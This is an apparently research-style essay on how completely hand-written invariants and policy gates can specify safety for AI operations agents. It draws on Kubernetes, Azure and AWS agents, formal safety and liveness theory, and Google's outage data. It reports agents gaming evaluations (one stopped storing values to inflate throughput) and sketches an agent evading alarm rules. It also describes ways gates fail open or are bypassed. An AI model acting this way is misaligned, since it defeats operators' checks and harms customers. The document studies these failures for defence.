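# How complete can hand-written invariants be as the safety specification for autonomous operations agents?

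## Operations agents and the rules written for them

An operations agent is an AI system that observes a running computer service, such as a web shop or a payment system, and can issue commands that change it, with or without human approval. For most of the history of cloud computing, on-call engineers did this work alone. When an alarm went off, an engineer read logs and dashboards, formed a theory of what had broken and typed a command to fix it. Operations agents take over some or all of these steps. Most current agents run on a large language model that can use the same monitoring tools and command lines as the engineers.

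A wrong command can bring down a working service, so companies put rules between the agent and the service. Engineers write many of these rules by hand. Some express an *invariant*, a condition on the system's state that must hold at all times, such as "at least three copies of this service are running". Others ban a kind of action, such as deleting a database. Here, a *rule* means either of these, written so that a program can check it. The *gate* is the program that checks a proposed action against the rules before the action takes effect. If the rules covered every way an agent could cause an outage, they would be a full safety specification, and passing the gate would mean that an action was safe. How close hand-written rules come to that is an open question, and part of the difficulty is defining "covered".

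### What the agents do

*Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent* (Samaddar, 2026) describes a staged outage that shows the usual cycle of detection, diagnosis and repair. Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's operations agent for its Azure cloud (SRE stands for site reliability engineering). Samaddar cut a demonstration web app off from its database. A health alarm fired, and the agent picked it up one second later. It queried the app's telemetry and found that all 80 calls to the database in the previous half hour had failed. It then confirmed that the database's name resolved and its port responded, which ruled out a broken network path. Next it read the database server's configuration and found that public network access was disabled. The app had no private connection to the database, so that setting explained the failure. The agent proposed several repairs, and Samaddar approved the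 quickest, which switched public access back on and added a firewall rule. Afterwards, 65 out of 65 calls succeeded. The episode took about 20 minutes, six of which the agent spent waiting for approval.

The product and its settings determine how much of this cycle an agent may finish alone. Microsoft offers two main run modes for Azure SRE Agent. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and a person approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but a new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode unless its author changes the setting. Microsoft says the agent can run any operation available in the Azure command line and that it runs read-only commands immediately.

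AWS Ops Agent, Amazon's equivalent, formerly named DevOps Agent, is stricter about changes. It proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and AWS promises that nothing runs until a person approves. AWS added the ability to make changes only recently, listing it in its *What's new* log under 25 August 2026, and customers have to switch it on.

Some teams don't let their agents make production changes. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. It has read-only access to the cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. In one case it posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after a 2:33 a.m. alarm, and the on-call engineer decided how to respond. An agent like this can still mislead people, but it hardly needs a replica rule.

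### Four terms from Kubernetes

Many online services run on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across a group of machines, called *nodes*. A *replica* is one running copy of a program, which Kubernetes wraps in a unit called a pod. A service normally has several replicas, ideally on different nodes, so that it survives the loss of any one. A *Deployment* is a record that names a program and the number of replicas it should have. Records of this kind make up the *desired state*. Kubernetes keeps comparing the desired state with what is running, and creates or removes replicas until the two match.

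*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes the same idea for whole cloud setups. Engineers declare the machines, networks and firewalls they want in a text file, and a tool works out the sequence of calls needed to reach that state. Declared state is convenient for writing safety rules because a program can read and test it before anything changes. However, the declared state and the real one can differ.

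### Two rules worked through

Take the replica rule first. In plain words: the checkout service must always have at least three copies. A gate that reads each new or edited Deployment for that service can test this in one line:

```
object.spec.replicas >= 3
```

Suppose the agent finds a node short of memory and proposes to cut checkout from five copies to one. The gate blocks the change. Now suppose the agent instead rolls out a new version of checkout that starts normally and then rejects every payment. The Deployment still specifies three copies, and three are running. The gate allows the rollout because the rule checks how many copies there are, not whether they work.

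The rule also has smaller gaps. The number in `spec.replicas` is the desired number of copies, so if two nodes fail and only one copy survives, the declared state still satisfies the rule even though the invariant in the plain sentence is false. The rule also applies only to the requests that reach it. Kubernetes treats a scaling command as a request to a separate endpoint, so a gate configured only for Deployments never receives it, and whoever writes the rule has to know to list that endpoint too. Deleting the Deployment is another kind of request and needs its own rule.

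Kubernetes has a built-in safeguard called the PodDisruptionBudget, but it applies only to eviction requests. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recommends it for keeping a minimum number of pods available during voluntary disruptions such as upgrades and node drains, which move a node's pods elsewhere, usually before maintenance. If the agent drains a node and this would leave checkout with fewer copies than the budget allows, Kubernetes blocks the eviction until a replacement is up. The budget cannot prevent machine failures, and it does not apply when someone deletes a pod directly, deletes the whole Deployment or lowers its replica count. A team with a budget of three can therefore still go to zero copies with one command.

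The second rule is a ban on public exposure: no database may accept connections from the public internet. For Azure's SQL servers the checkable form is again short:

```
server.publicNetworkAccess == "Disabled"
```

This rule blocks the command that the agent used to repair the web app in Samaddar's demonstration. It also allows the command that caused the outage, since Samaddar's script broke the app by setting public access to "Disabled", which complies with the rule even though it cut the database off from its only client. Admitting only the app's own addresses would have failed the check too, because it relies on the same public endpoint. A private connection would have passed, but Samaddar ranks it as the slowest option to set up. The ban is still a reasonable rule, because a leaked customer database can cost far more than an hour of downtime, and Samaddar warns against using the agent's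 quick fix in production, since it admits traffic from any Azure service. But the ban protects confidentiality, and it is easy to mistake it for protection against outages, even though in this case it would have hindered recovery from one.

Bans on actions raise the same problem in a cruder form. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database on AWS, then asked the agent to carry out its own repair plan. The agent could not, because AWS's list of supported actions did not include adding an inbound firewall rule. It did complete the repair in a second scenario, where the fault was a missing network route. Takayama also quotes AWS documentation that says the agent refuses to delete resources or edit the permission boundaries that constrain it, even if the operator approves. Refusing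 deletions is sensible in general, but in another of Samaddar's tests, a similar ban in Azure SRE Agent blocked a `Remove-Job` command, which clears the records of background jobs on one machine.

### Where the gate sits

In Kubernetes, the natural place for a gate is the server that receives all requests to change the desired state. People, scripts and agents all go through it, so the gate does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Engineers write the rules as code, then version and review them like any other code, a practice known as *policy-as-code*.

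Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service has a ready-made set of such rules, called Deployment Safeguards, with two levels. At the Warn level, the user sees a message but the request goes through. At the Enforce level, the gate rejects the request or, in some cases, corrects it. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a Deployment with two replicas and no instruction to spread them over different nodes, so one crashed node could take out both. Kubernetes creates this Deployment with a warning under Warn, but returns an error and doesn't create it under Enforce.

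The same documentation describes several ways to avoid the checks. The checks run when someone creates or updates a resource, and administrators can exempt whole namespaces, which are named subdivisions of a cluster. The system also fails open, admitting requests without validation if Gatekeeper, the checking program, does not respond. Microsoft chose this so that an unresponsive Gatekeeper would not block deployments. That is a fair choice for a company whose own repairs have to pass the same checks, but an outage affecting Gatekeeper also suspends the rules.

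Other designs put the gate elsewhere. Takayama reports that when an operator approves a change by AWS's agent, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation, so the cloud's permission system blocks anything else. In a walkthrough by AWS, a coding tool turns the agent's plan into a proposed edit to the code or configuration files, a developer reviews the edit, and the normal deployment pipeline carries it out. Approval buttons are also a gate of sorts, though a person's judgment replaces the rule. Azure SRE Agent shows these buttons only for infrastructure operations, and it sends emails and queries outside data sources without them.

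### Read tools, write tools and gates

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, give this arrangement a formal shape. Their survey covers agents for network operations (NetOps) and for IT operations more broadly (AIOps). It defines what an agent may do at autonomy level $k$ as a triple, which in simplified notation reads:

$$A_k = (R_k,\ W_k,\ G_k)$$

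$R_k$ contains the tools that only query the system and $W_k$ the tools that can change it. $G_k$ is the set of gates, which the agent must have no way to bypass. The levels run from a read-only assistant, through an analyst that diagnoses and a planner that can execute a few approved kinds of change, up to a controller that repairs the system continuously without waiting for anyone. A gate is a function

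$$g_k(a, E, \Pi, \mathcal{I}) \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $a$ is the proposed action, $E$ the record of every tool call so far with its output, $\Pi$ the organization's policy and $\mathcal{I}$ the set of invariants. It returns 1 only if the policy permits the action, the evidence supports it and the invariants hold. Every change that the agent executes must have received a 1. The agent must also have collected the required evidence, stayed within its budgets of time, cost and risk, and followed the agreed procedure for gradual rollout, rollback and audit.

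For repairs to a running service, Bilal and colleagues propose four conditions on the state that the action would produce:

- Latency: $\Pr[L_{p99}(s_{t+1}) \le L_{\max}] \ge 1 - \epsilon$. With high probability, 99% of requests will still finish within the time limit.
- Error budget: $B_{\text{err}}(t+1) \ge B_{\min}$. The service keeps a minimum reserve of the failures it can afford over a period.
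- Blast radius: $|\mathcal{U}_{\text{affected}}(a_t)| \le \beta_{\max}$. The action touches no more than a fixed number of users.
- Dependencies: $\text{Reachable}(G_{\text{dep}}^{t+1}, S_{\text{critical}}) = \text{true}$. The critical services stay reachable.

These are much closer to what operators care about than a replica count. The version of checkout that rejects every payment would probably fail the error-budget condition, if the gate had a way to predict the errors. That is a large "if". The latency condition needs a forecast of a system in the middle of an incident, and Bilal and colleagues present all four as templates that somebody still has to fill in with an estimator, a time horizon and thresholds. Somebody also has to write down which services belong to $S_{\text{critical}}$, so the problem of the incomplete list comes back one level up. (A no-regression condition, which only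 asks that measured health be no worse than before, would avoid some of these choices.)

The survey also states that a sound gate guarantees only the properties in its model. Stale evidence, a bug in the checker or an unmodeled part of the system can each defeat it. None of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues examined had been evaluated on the complete chain from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback.

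### Four classes of outage

A list of rules is complete to the extent that outages fall within it, so measuring completeness means sorting outages by their relation to the rules. Four classes are enough for this, with an invented example of each:

| Class | What happened | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and checked | The outage broke a rule that somebody had written and a program was checking | The agent cut checkout to one copy while the replica rule was running at the Warn level |
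| Stated but unchecked | The outage broke a guarantee written down somewhere that nothing checked at the moment that mattered | The runbook promised a working backup, and the agent restored the database from an empty file |
| Unstated but expressible | Nobody had written the rule, but somebody could have, over data the gate can see | The agent set login sessions to expire after zero seconds, and no rule gave a minimum |
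| Not expressible | No rule over data the gate can see would have stopped the outage without also blocking normal work | The agent rolled out a routine update that crashed on one rare combination of orders |

Let $n_1$ to $n_4$ be the number of outages in each class, in the order of the table, and $N$ their total. Rules could have stopped at most a fraction $(n_1+n_2+n_3)/N$ of the outages, and only if the people writing them had thought of everything and the checks had always worked. A company could have stopped a fraction $(n_1+n_2)/N$ by properly enforcing the rules it had already written. Only the difference between these fractions, $n_3/N$, measures what was missing from the list, and it can be large.

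A working gate prevents outages, so a collection of outages contains "stated and checked" cases only where enforcement broke down. A low $n_1$ might therefore mean that the rules are excellent or that there are hardly any. The boundary between the last two classes depends on what data is available to the gate and on hindsight. Access to error rates from a trial on a few users makes it possible to express rules that cannot be expressed with configuration files alone. Once the cause of an outage is known, it is nearly always possible to think of a rule that would have caught it, but it is much harder to say whether anyone would have written that rule beforehand or tolerated its false alarms.

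The same distinctions make the phrase "violates no stated invariant" ambiguous. Suppose an agent reduces checkout to one copy and logs no violation. Perhaps the team never wrote a replica rule, though it easily could have. Perhaps the rule is on an internal wiki page that no program has ever read. Or perhaps the rule is in the gate but Gatekeeper failed to respond, in which case Kubernetes admits the request as it would a compliant one. The log entry is consistent with all three cases, so it is reassuring only if a check of the relevant rule ran and passed.

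Instructions in an agent's prompt are a common source of this confusion. For a test involving an overloaded machine, Samaddar instructed the agent never to kill a critical system process and to call a human instead. Bilal and colleagues argue that the line between low-risk and high-risk actions has to be in the enforced policy, not in prompt text. One reason is that prompt text can be inconsistent. In Samaddar's instructions, a PowerShell process is suspicious above 80 seconds of processor time in one line, but the threshold for stopping it is 60 in another. The ban on killing system processes ("do NOT kill") is clear, but in a prompt it works only if the model follows it. If the agent had killed one anyway and taken the machine down, the outage would count as stated but unchecked.

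## Theory: what a list of invariants can and cannot guarantee

Unlike an instruction in a prompt, a rule enforced by a gate has a short proof that holds for any model. But the proof depends on assumptions about the service, and production systems routinely violate some of them.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let $s$ be the state of the service, $a$ an action that the agent proposes and $I_1, \dots, I_n$ the invariants. Let $f(s,a)$ be the gate's prediction of the state after the action. The gate permits the action only if every invariant holds in the predicted state:

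$$\text{permit}(a,s) = 1 \iff I_k(f(s,a)) \text{ is true for every } k = 1, \dots, n$$

If all the invariants hold in the initial state $s_0$, they hold in every later state. The proof is by induction. Suppose they hold in $s_t$. If the gate rejects the next action, the state stays the same, so they still hold. If the gate permits an action $a$, the next state is $f(s_t,a)$, and the gate has just checked that every invariant holds there. Either way, they hold in $s_{t+1}$.

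The argument never mentions how the agent chose $a$. The agent can be confused, or acting on malicious text that somebody planted in a log file, and the conclusion is the same. It does need four things to be true of the service and the gate:

- Healthy start: all the invariants hold in $s_0$.
- Correct prediction: $f(s,a)$ is the state that the action really produces.
- Fresh check: the service is still in state $s$ when the action takes effect.
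- No other writer: nothing changes the state without passing the gate.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves a theorem of this kind for a design called Agentic Redux. (An ontology here is a structured description of a field's objects, processes and policies.) The agents cannot change anything themselves. Each one reads part of the shared state and sends proposals to a central program, which computes the candidate state, tests the invariants in order and commits the change only if all pass. Sterling applies the design to billing for drug tests in Arizona and to the disclosure of security vulnerabilities. In both cases, the state is a set of records that the central program writes, one proposal at a time, so the last three assumptions hold by construction. However, some disclosure rules depend on outside facts, such as whether a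 vendor has released a patch, and Sterling leaves it to the surrounding software to record those correctly.

The theorem is harder to apply to a running service, because the service's state consists of programs and machines, which a record only describes. When a machine fails, that state changes without passing through the gate. The theorem applies to the declared state in Kubernetes, provided the gate covers every endpoint and rejects requests when the checker is down. It then guarantees only that the *declared* number of checkout replicas never drops below three.

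A check can also easily be out of date by the time an agent acts. Sterling gives an example in which two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget on its own, so if the agents check separately and act at the same moment, they overspend by $5,000. The same thing can happen with checkout if it has four copies and two agents each drain a node that holds one of them. Each agent finds that three copies would remain, but the service ends up with two. A single gate that handles proposals one at a time would catch the second purchase and the second drain. A stale check also contributed to the AWS outage of October 2025.

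### Why recovery is not an invariant

A list of invariants can't express some requirements, however well the gate works. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a program execution as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots$ and a property as a set of such sequences, then defines two classes of property.

A *safety property* states that some bad thing never happens. If an execution violates it, there is a definite point by which the bad thing has happened, and no continuation can undo it:

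$$\sigma \notin P \implies \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$, and $\beta$ ranges over all infinite continuations. A *liveness property* states that some good thing eventually happens. However badly things have gone so far, some continuation still satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

where $\alpha$ is any finite sequence of states.

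Every invariant is a safety property. "At least three copies are always running" fails in the first state with two copies, and starting more copies later doesn't change that. "The service eventually recovers" is a liveness property. Even if checkout has been down for six days, the property hasn't been violated, because the service could still recover in the next minute. There is no state in which a program could report a violation, so there is no invariant to check.

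Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof takes the smallest safety property $\bar P$ that contains $P$, and lets $L$ be the set of all executions except those in $\bar P$ but outside $P$. Then $\bar P \cap L = P$, and a short topological argument shows that $L$ is a liveness property. So a requirement like "restore the service without losing any orders" has a liveness part, restoring the service, and a safety part, losing no orders. A list of invariants can express only the safety part. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows that the two parts also need different kinds of proof. A safety proof relies on an invariant that every step preserves, as in the induction above. A liveness proof relies on well-foundedness, which usually means finding a quantity that shrinks with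 every step and cannot shrink forever. An agent that is still guessing at the cause of an outage can rarely identify such a quantity.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a gate that works by monitoring an execution and stopping it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to decide from what has happened so far. If it stops an execution that could still have satisfied the policy, it blocks something the policy allows, so it may step in only when no continuation is acceptable. Every violation of a safety property reaches such a point. A monitor that can also insert or suppress actions, for example by starting a rollback itself, can enforce somewhat more, but somebody has to write the rollback, and it has to work.

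One way out is to add a deadline. "Checkout recovers within 30 minutes of an alarm" is a safety property, because a program can tell at minute 30 whether it has been violated, then log the violation and report it to an engineer. However, the gate still can't enforce the deadline, because a monitor can observe time passing but can't control it (Basin et al., 2012). Blocking every command would make a missed deadline more likely. The deadline also means that a repair is judged by its speed. A repair that removes the cause in 31 minutes is a violation, even though a 20-minute repair that leaves the database open to traffic from any Azure service, like the quick fix in Samaddar's demonstration, would comply.

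Sterling's theorem covers only safety, and he defers liveness to a later paper. This omission matters more for operations than for billing, because a gate that rejects every proposal satisfies the theorem but would keep the service down during an outage.

### States and sequences that the rules do not separate

A gate works only from a partial observation $o(s)$ of the state $s$, such as the records in Kubernetes. If $o(s_1) = o(s_2)$, it must give the same answer in both states, whatever its rules are.

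Suppose an orders database has a primary copy and a standby. The primary's disk is failing, and the agent proposes to promote the standby and delete the primary. The service could be in either of two states:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Database copies running | 2 | 2 |
| Health checks | Pass | Pass |
| Standby last received data | 1 second ago | 6 hours ago |
| Effect of the proposed action | Repairs the service | Destroys six hours of orders |

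If the gate can read only the first two rows, it cannot distinguish A from B. Permitting the action is fatal in B, and rejecting it prolongs the outage in A, so no rule over these two rows is right in both cases. An outage in B therefore counts as not expressible. If the gate can also read the third row, a one-line rule can distinguish the two cases, and the same outage counts as unstated but expressible.

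Another pair then appears, because a standby that received data one second ago may have copied a faulty deletion from the primary. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that adding detail to a model of a deployment environment moves the model's boundary but cannot show that nothing important is still outside it.

The order of events can also cause harm, even when every step is permitted. For example, a rule might require the orders database to always have a backup less than 24 hours old.

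1. To free disk space, the agent cuts the time that the system keeps backups from 30 days to one. The system deletes the older backups, but last night's is still there, so the gate permits it.
2. The agent runs a routine data migration, which has a bug that blanks the delivery address in older orders. A recent backup still exists, so the gate permits this too.
3. The nightly backup runs and replaces the last good copy with a copy of the damaged data. The newest backup is minutes old, and the rule still holds.

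Shorter retention would have been harmless without the bug, and with 30 days of backups an engineer could have restored the addresses. A rule such as "always keep one backup from before the latest migration" would work, but the gate needs a record of when migrations ran. Sterling's invariants are functions of only the new state, not the action or the earlier state, so any history they need has to be stored in the state. One of his disclosure rules uses stored history in this way to limit how many reports are sent to one software maintainer within a sliding window of time.

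So harmful sequences of actions are less of a barrier than hidden data, at least in principle. In practice, they are hard to think of. With 50 permitted kinds of action, there are 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples, too many to review by hand.

### What stricter rules cost

The natural response is to add rules. Let $A_n(s)$ be the set of actions that a gate with $n$ rules permits in state $s$. Another rule can only shrink it:

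$$A_{n+1}(s) \subseteq A_n(s)$$

The lost actions include repairs as well as dangerous actions. The rule "Never delete a primary unless the standby's data is less than ten seconds old" prevents the disaster in state B. It also blocks the correct repair in state A whenever the gate cannot read the age of the standby's data, which tends to happen when machines are failing.

Assuming that the system starts out healthy causes a worse problem. Teams call on an operations agent when something has already broken, so the current state may well violate an invariant. Suppose several nodes fail, checkout is down to one running copy, and the gate requires at least three *running* copies. The agent finds room for one more, but the gate rejects the repair because the predicted state has only two. The formula requires every invariant to hold after the action, so a partial improvement isn't enough. An unrelated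 violation can also block a repair. If the newest database backup is 30 hours old, the gate rejects any repair to checkout that doesn't also produce a new backup, because the predicted state still breaks the backup rule.

A gate that checks the declared number of copies avoids the first of these traps because that number never changed, but for the same reason it cannot detect the loss. A no-regression condition would allow the service to go from one copy to two.

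Sterling's design sends hard cases to a person. An invariant can return "escalate" instead of "reject", which puts the proposal in a queue. The person may then commit a change that violates the invariants, as long as the log records the decision. The theorem holds only if every change the person commits happens to preserve the invariants. Sterling's proof also assumes that all other activity stops until the person decides, so that the decision applies to the current state. This assumption is reasonable for a billing claim, but stopping all other activity during an outage would be harmful.

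Sterling's design also allows invariants that apply only in certain phases. For example, a team could suspend the replica rule while an incident is open. It would then need another rule for who may declare an incident, and the agent probably shouldn't be allowed to.

### Agents that search for what the rules allow

A gap in the rules does little harm if the agent is unlikely to come across it. A script that only restarts servers, for example, will never run into a gap in the backup rule. But alignment researchers argue that a capable agent's search for ways to reach its goal leads it to the gaps.

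Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an online encyclopedia entry, explains that when designers forbid a plan $X$ that an agent's goal favors, the next-best plan is often a close neighbor $X'$ that falls just outside the ban. In its example, programmers forbid an AI built to make people happy from giving people heroin. The AI turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the banned list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses the same problem for an agent that maximizes a reward subject to added constraints. The banned behavior probably scored well on the reward, and adding a constraint doesn't change the reward.

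In operations, an agent might be asked to clear an alarm about slow responses caused by a database query that is hard to fix. The rules forbid deleting the alarm, so the agent raises its threshold. When the team forbids that, the agent points the alarm at a page that always loads quickly. When the team forbids that too, the agent returns an instant error to every customer whose request would have been slow.

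Arbital gives three conditions for the argument. The agent must be searching for means to an end, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the close variants of a banned plan, and the designers must be unable to define exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, since every square can be checked. Cloud operations easily meets it, because Microsoft's agent can run any Azure command-line operation. The third condition also holds, since "the alarm is clear" is only a stand-in for "customers can pay".

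The first condition is the disputed one. A critic commenting on Arbital's page argues that people will probably never build a system that maximizes a goal minus a few ad hoc penalties, because the approach looks doomed from the start. The reply is that other designs will probably also turn out to maximize something once someone works out the details. Current operations agents are language models with tools, and neither description fits them neatly. But they do search, in that they try a command, read the error and try another.

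Krentsel and colleagues give two examples from software engineering where such a search found an omission. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. It reported about six times the throughput because it had stopped saving the values and was regenerating the predictable ones used in the test. Another optimizer had to balance the load between components of an AI model and did so by sending no traffic to some of them. Krentsel and colleagues also note that the agent learns more about what the evaluator will accept from every score and error message. An agent can learn the same kind of information from a gate that names the failed rule when it rejects a command, although the name also helps an honest agent find a permitted repair.

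Arbital advises listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. AWS's list of supported actions is a small example, and in Takayama's test it blocked the correct repair. A list of permitted actions rules out unusual workarounds, but it doesn't help with the backup example, where every action is ordinary.

### One missing attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about objectives that omit things people care about. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, which for a cloud service might be speed, redundancy, length of backups and money saved. Utility $U$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. The constraint $C(s) \le 0$ represents limited resources, where $C$ is continuous and also increases with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum $b_i$. The agent's objective increases with only $J <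 L$ of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the agent raises it as far as the constraints allow.

Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute left out of the score ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, which would increase the score.

The second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this to be disastrous. Suppose that for every level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any $u$, however low, optimization eventually takes utility to $u$ or below, provided that the minimum of some ignored attribute is low enough.

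The theorem concerns objectives, while a gate imposes constraints, but a rule of the form "attribute $k$ must stay at or above $c_k$" fits into the model directly by raising the minimum from $b_k$ to $c_k$. If the objective ignores redundancy, the agent will push it down to the floor and leave it there. A team that normally ran five copies and wrote "at least three" as an emergency minimum would get three. An ignored attribute without a floor still falls to its natural minimum, and one such attribute is enough for the second theorem to apply. If 99 of 100 ignored attributes have floors, the possible loss through the last one is still unlimited. If all 100 have floors, utility can never fall below its value with every attribute at its minimum.

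The result therefore carries over, but the model makes extreme assumptions. Its agent optimizes without end, and every attribute competes with every other for resources. In contrast, an agent that spends 20 minutes repairing a firewall setting takes nothing away from the backups. The model better fits an agent that cuts cloud costs month after month, since standby copies and old backups only add to those costs. Real rules, such as the one on replicas, are also looser than floors on the attributes that people care about.

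Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. A suitably chosen objective then matches true utility exactly, but they concede that this constraint is hard to impose when the set of attributes is large and unknown. A no-regression condition is a partial version of this remedy that covers only the attributes that feed into the health measurement. The second remedy is for a person to update the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes no resources, the objective always contains the attributes that matter most at that moment, and the agent changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The last condition is a problem for operations agents, which are attractive largely because they act faster than people.

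In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) trace the danger to the agent's competence. They study objectives that score outcomes and are fixed in advance. They give conditions under which nearly any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. One example is an agent that maintains power-grid software and is scored on the number of outages and on simulation tests. If it acted at random, it would probably do little damage, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Their theorems don't cover gates, but they are a reason to doubt that a list of rules that has held for a year against one model will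 hold against a much stronger successor.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied the problem of incomplete lists in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance, but real contracts never do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list the usual reasons as mistakes, terms that are hard to enforce, and the effort of thinking everything through and writing it down. All three apply to rules for a gate. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models and calls complete contracts practically infeasible, in part because nobody can enumerate the possible outcomes.

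Human contracts mostly work anyway, because law and custom fill in the missing terms. An engineer hired to repair checkout knows not to delete the order history, even though the contract doesn't mention it. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing and can often fill in missing terms too, which may be the best argument against applying the nearest unblocked strategy too literally to today's agents. It is unclear how reliably a model does this while pursuing a goal, and Krentsel and colleagues think that nobody can count on it. In their key-value example, it had not occurred to them to write down that a store must store what its clients give it.

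Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two gaps. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and the requirements they have written. The *model gap* is the difference between the real environment and the one the check assumes. For a gate, the requirement gap concerns the list $I_1, \dots, I_n$, and the model gap includes the prediction $f$. They argue that in an open, changing system nobody can generally certify either gap as closed, because the evidence would have to cover intentions that people have not yet formed and conditions that have not yet occurred. Bounded problems are an exception. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, one can state the required output for every pair of inputs and prove that the circuit delivers it, though the proof does not cover heat or power consumption. A live service is far from bounded in this way.

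### The case for written rules

Written rules still have value, and the alternatives have weaknesses too. Many agent systems ask a second language model whether a change looks acceptable. That model may catch hazards that no rule mentions, but its answer isn't guaranteed to be correct. Sterling's theorem holds even if the agents' proposals come from hallucination, tool errors or a deliberate attack, or the code that computes the new state has bugs, because the central program checks the result before committing it. The check can also be quick and simple. An agent may need many steps to find the right repair, but testing a candidate state against a list takes very few.

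Written rules also leave a record that people can audit. Each decision in Sterling's design adds exactly one entry to a log that nobody can edit afterwards, and an entry for a rejected or escalated proposal records the invariant that failed. After an incident, engineers can see which rules ran and the result of each, which is much easier than reconstructing a model's judgment.

But the guarantee covers the rules exactly as written. Sterling puts badly specified invariants outside the scope of his theorem: "the system will enforce it, but misbehave with respect to real-world application." A gate that met all four assumptions would always enforce the ban on public database access, so it would reject the quick repair in Samaddar's demonstration and log the correct reason.

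## Collections of incident reports: what causes outages, and how many a rule could have stopped

A guarantee that covers only the written rules is more useful if most outages break a rule that somebody could have written. The evidence on this comes mainly from postmortems, which companies write after an incident to record its causes and the repairs. Researchers have sorted several large collections of incidents by cause, but they did not record whether each outage broke such a rule, so readers have to infer the share that did from categories made for another purpose. Google's network engineers have come closest to measuring that share.

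### One gate and five years of outages

*CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes a gate for Google's cluster networks, which connect the servers inside a data center. The programs that plan upgrades, repairs and expansions send requests to a thin layer of software, and only that layer has access to the controls of the switches and routers. An operations agent behind a gate would be in much the same position as those programs.

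A program normally has to *drain* a piece of equipment, or move its traffic elsewhere, before changing it. The gate holds back any drain that would leave too little capacity in some part of the network. Most parts consist of four independent sections, three of which can carry the full load, so one can be out of service at a time. The gate also limits how many clusters can be operated on at once, and it stops the work if packet loss or another health signal gets worse.

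Liu, Scott and colleagues reviewed every outage from 2018 to 2022 that a management operation triggered and in which at least one cluster lost 5% of its packets for five minutes or more. Many of these outages happened before Google installed the gate, so for those they asked whether it would have helped.

| Mechanism | Share of outages it did or would have prevented or mitigated |
|---|---|
| Rate limits, health monitoring and automatic stop | 74% |
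| Minimum capacity | 47% |
| Static backup routes to the wide-area network | 21% |
| Isolation of clusters from one another | 11% |
| At least one of these | 84% |
| None | 16% |

The 84% is probably too high an estimate of the outages that rules could have stopped. It includes outages that the gate would only have shortened or contained, and the backup routes are a fallback rather than a rule. The minimum capacity is the only entry that is clearly an invariant, and it applies to 47%. The engineers were also judging their own system, although Google requires them to reproduce an outage's conditions in a test environment and confirm that new gate features work.

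The sample is also small, and Liu, Scott and colleagues say that it cannot support claims of statistical significance. The smallest set that fits all six percentages is 19 outages, 16 of them covered. If there were 19, a 95% confidence interval for the 84% would run from about 62% to 94%.

In one case, a bug in a program for removing old rack switches caused it to order removals in several blocks of the network instead of one. Several planning systems passed the order on, but the gate rejected it because some of the switches were still carrying traffic. Nobody had to foresee the bug, because the rule described when removal is safe rather than how an order might be wrong. Rules like this are hard to find, however. Minimum capacity is the only invariant that Liu, Scott and colleagues have found to apply to every kind of operation.

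The gate also missed some outages. Technicians unplugged live cables, which no program could prevent. In another case, the capacity rule was running, but its formula ignored that some links were slower than others, so the network became congested without breaking the rule. Some rate limiting was already in place during most of the outages, but without the other mechanisms the network could still degrade slowly within the permitted rate.

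Health checks also missed a failure in which one program mistakenly removed many live rack switches. The monitors detected no packet loss because the monitoring system had shut down the test programs running behind those switches. A no-regression condition based on those monitors would have passed.

Between 2018 and 2022, the number of these incidents fell by 73% relative to the size of the network, and their total duration by 82%. Google could not run a controlled trial because customers would not have accepted one, and the figures vary widely from year to year, with 2.36 times as many incidents in 2019 as in 2018. Still, the gate was the company's main investment in reliability over the period, so it probably accounts for much of the decline.

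### Assumptions that nobody had written down

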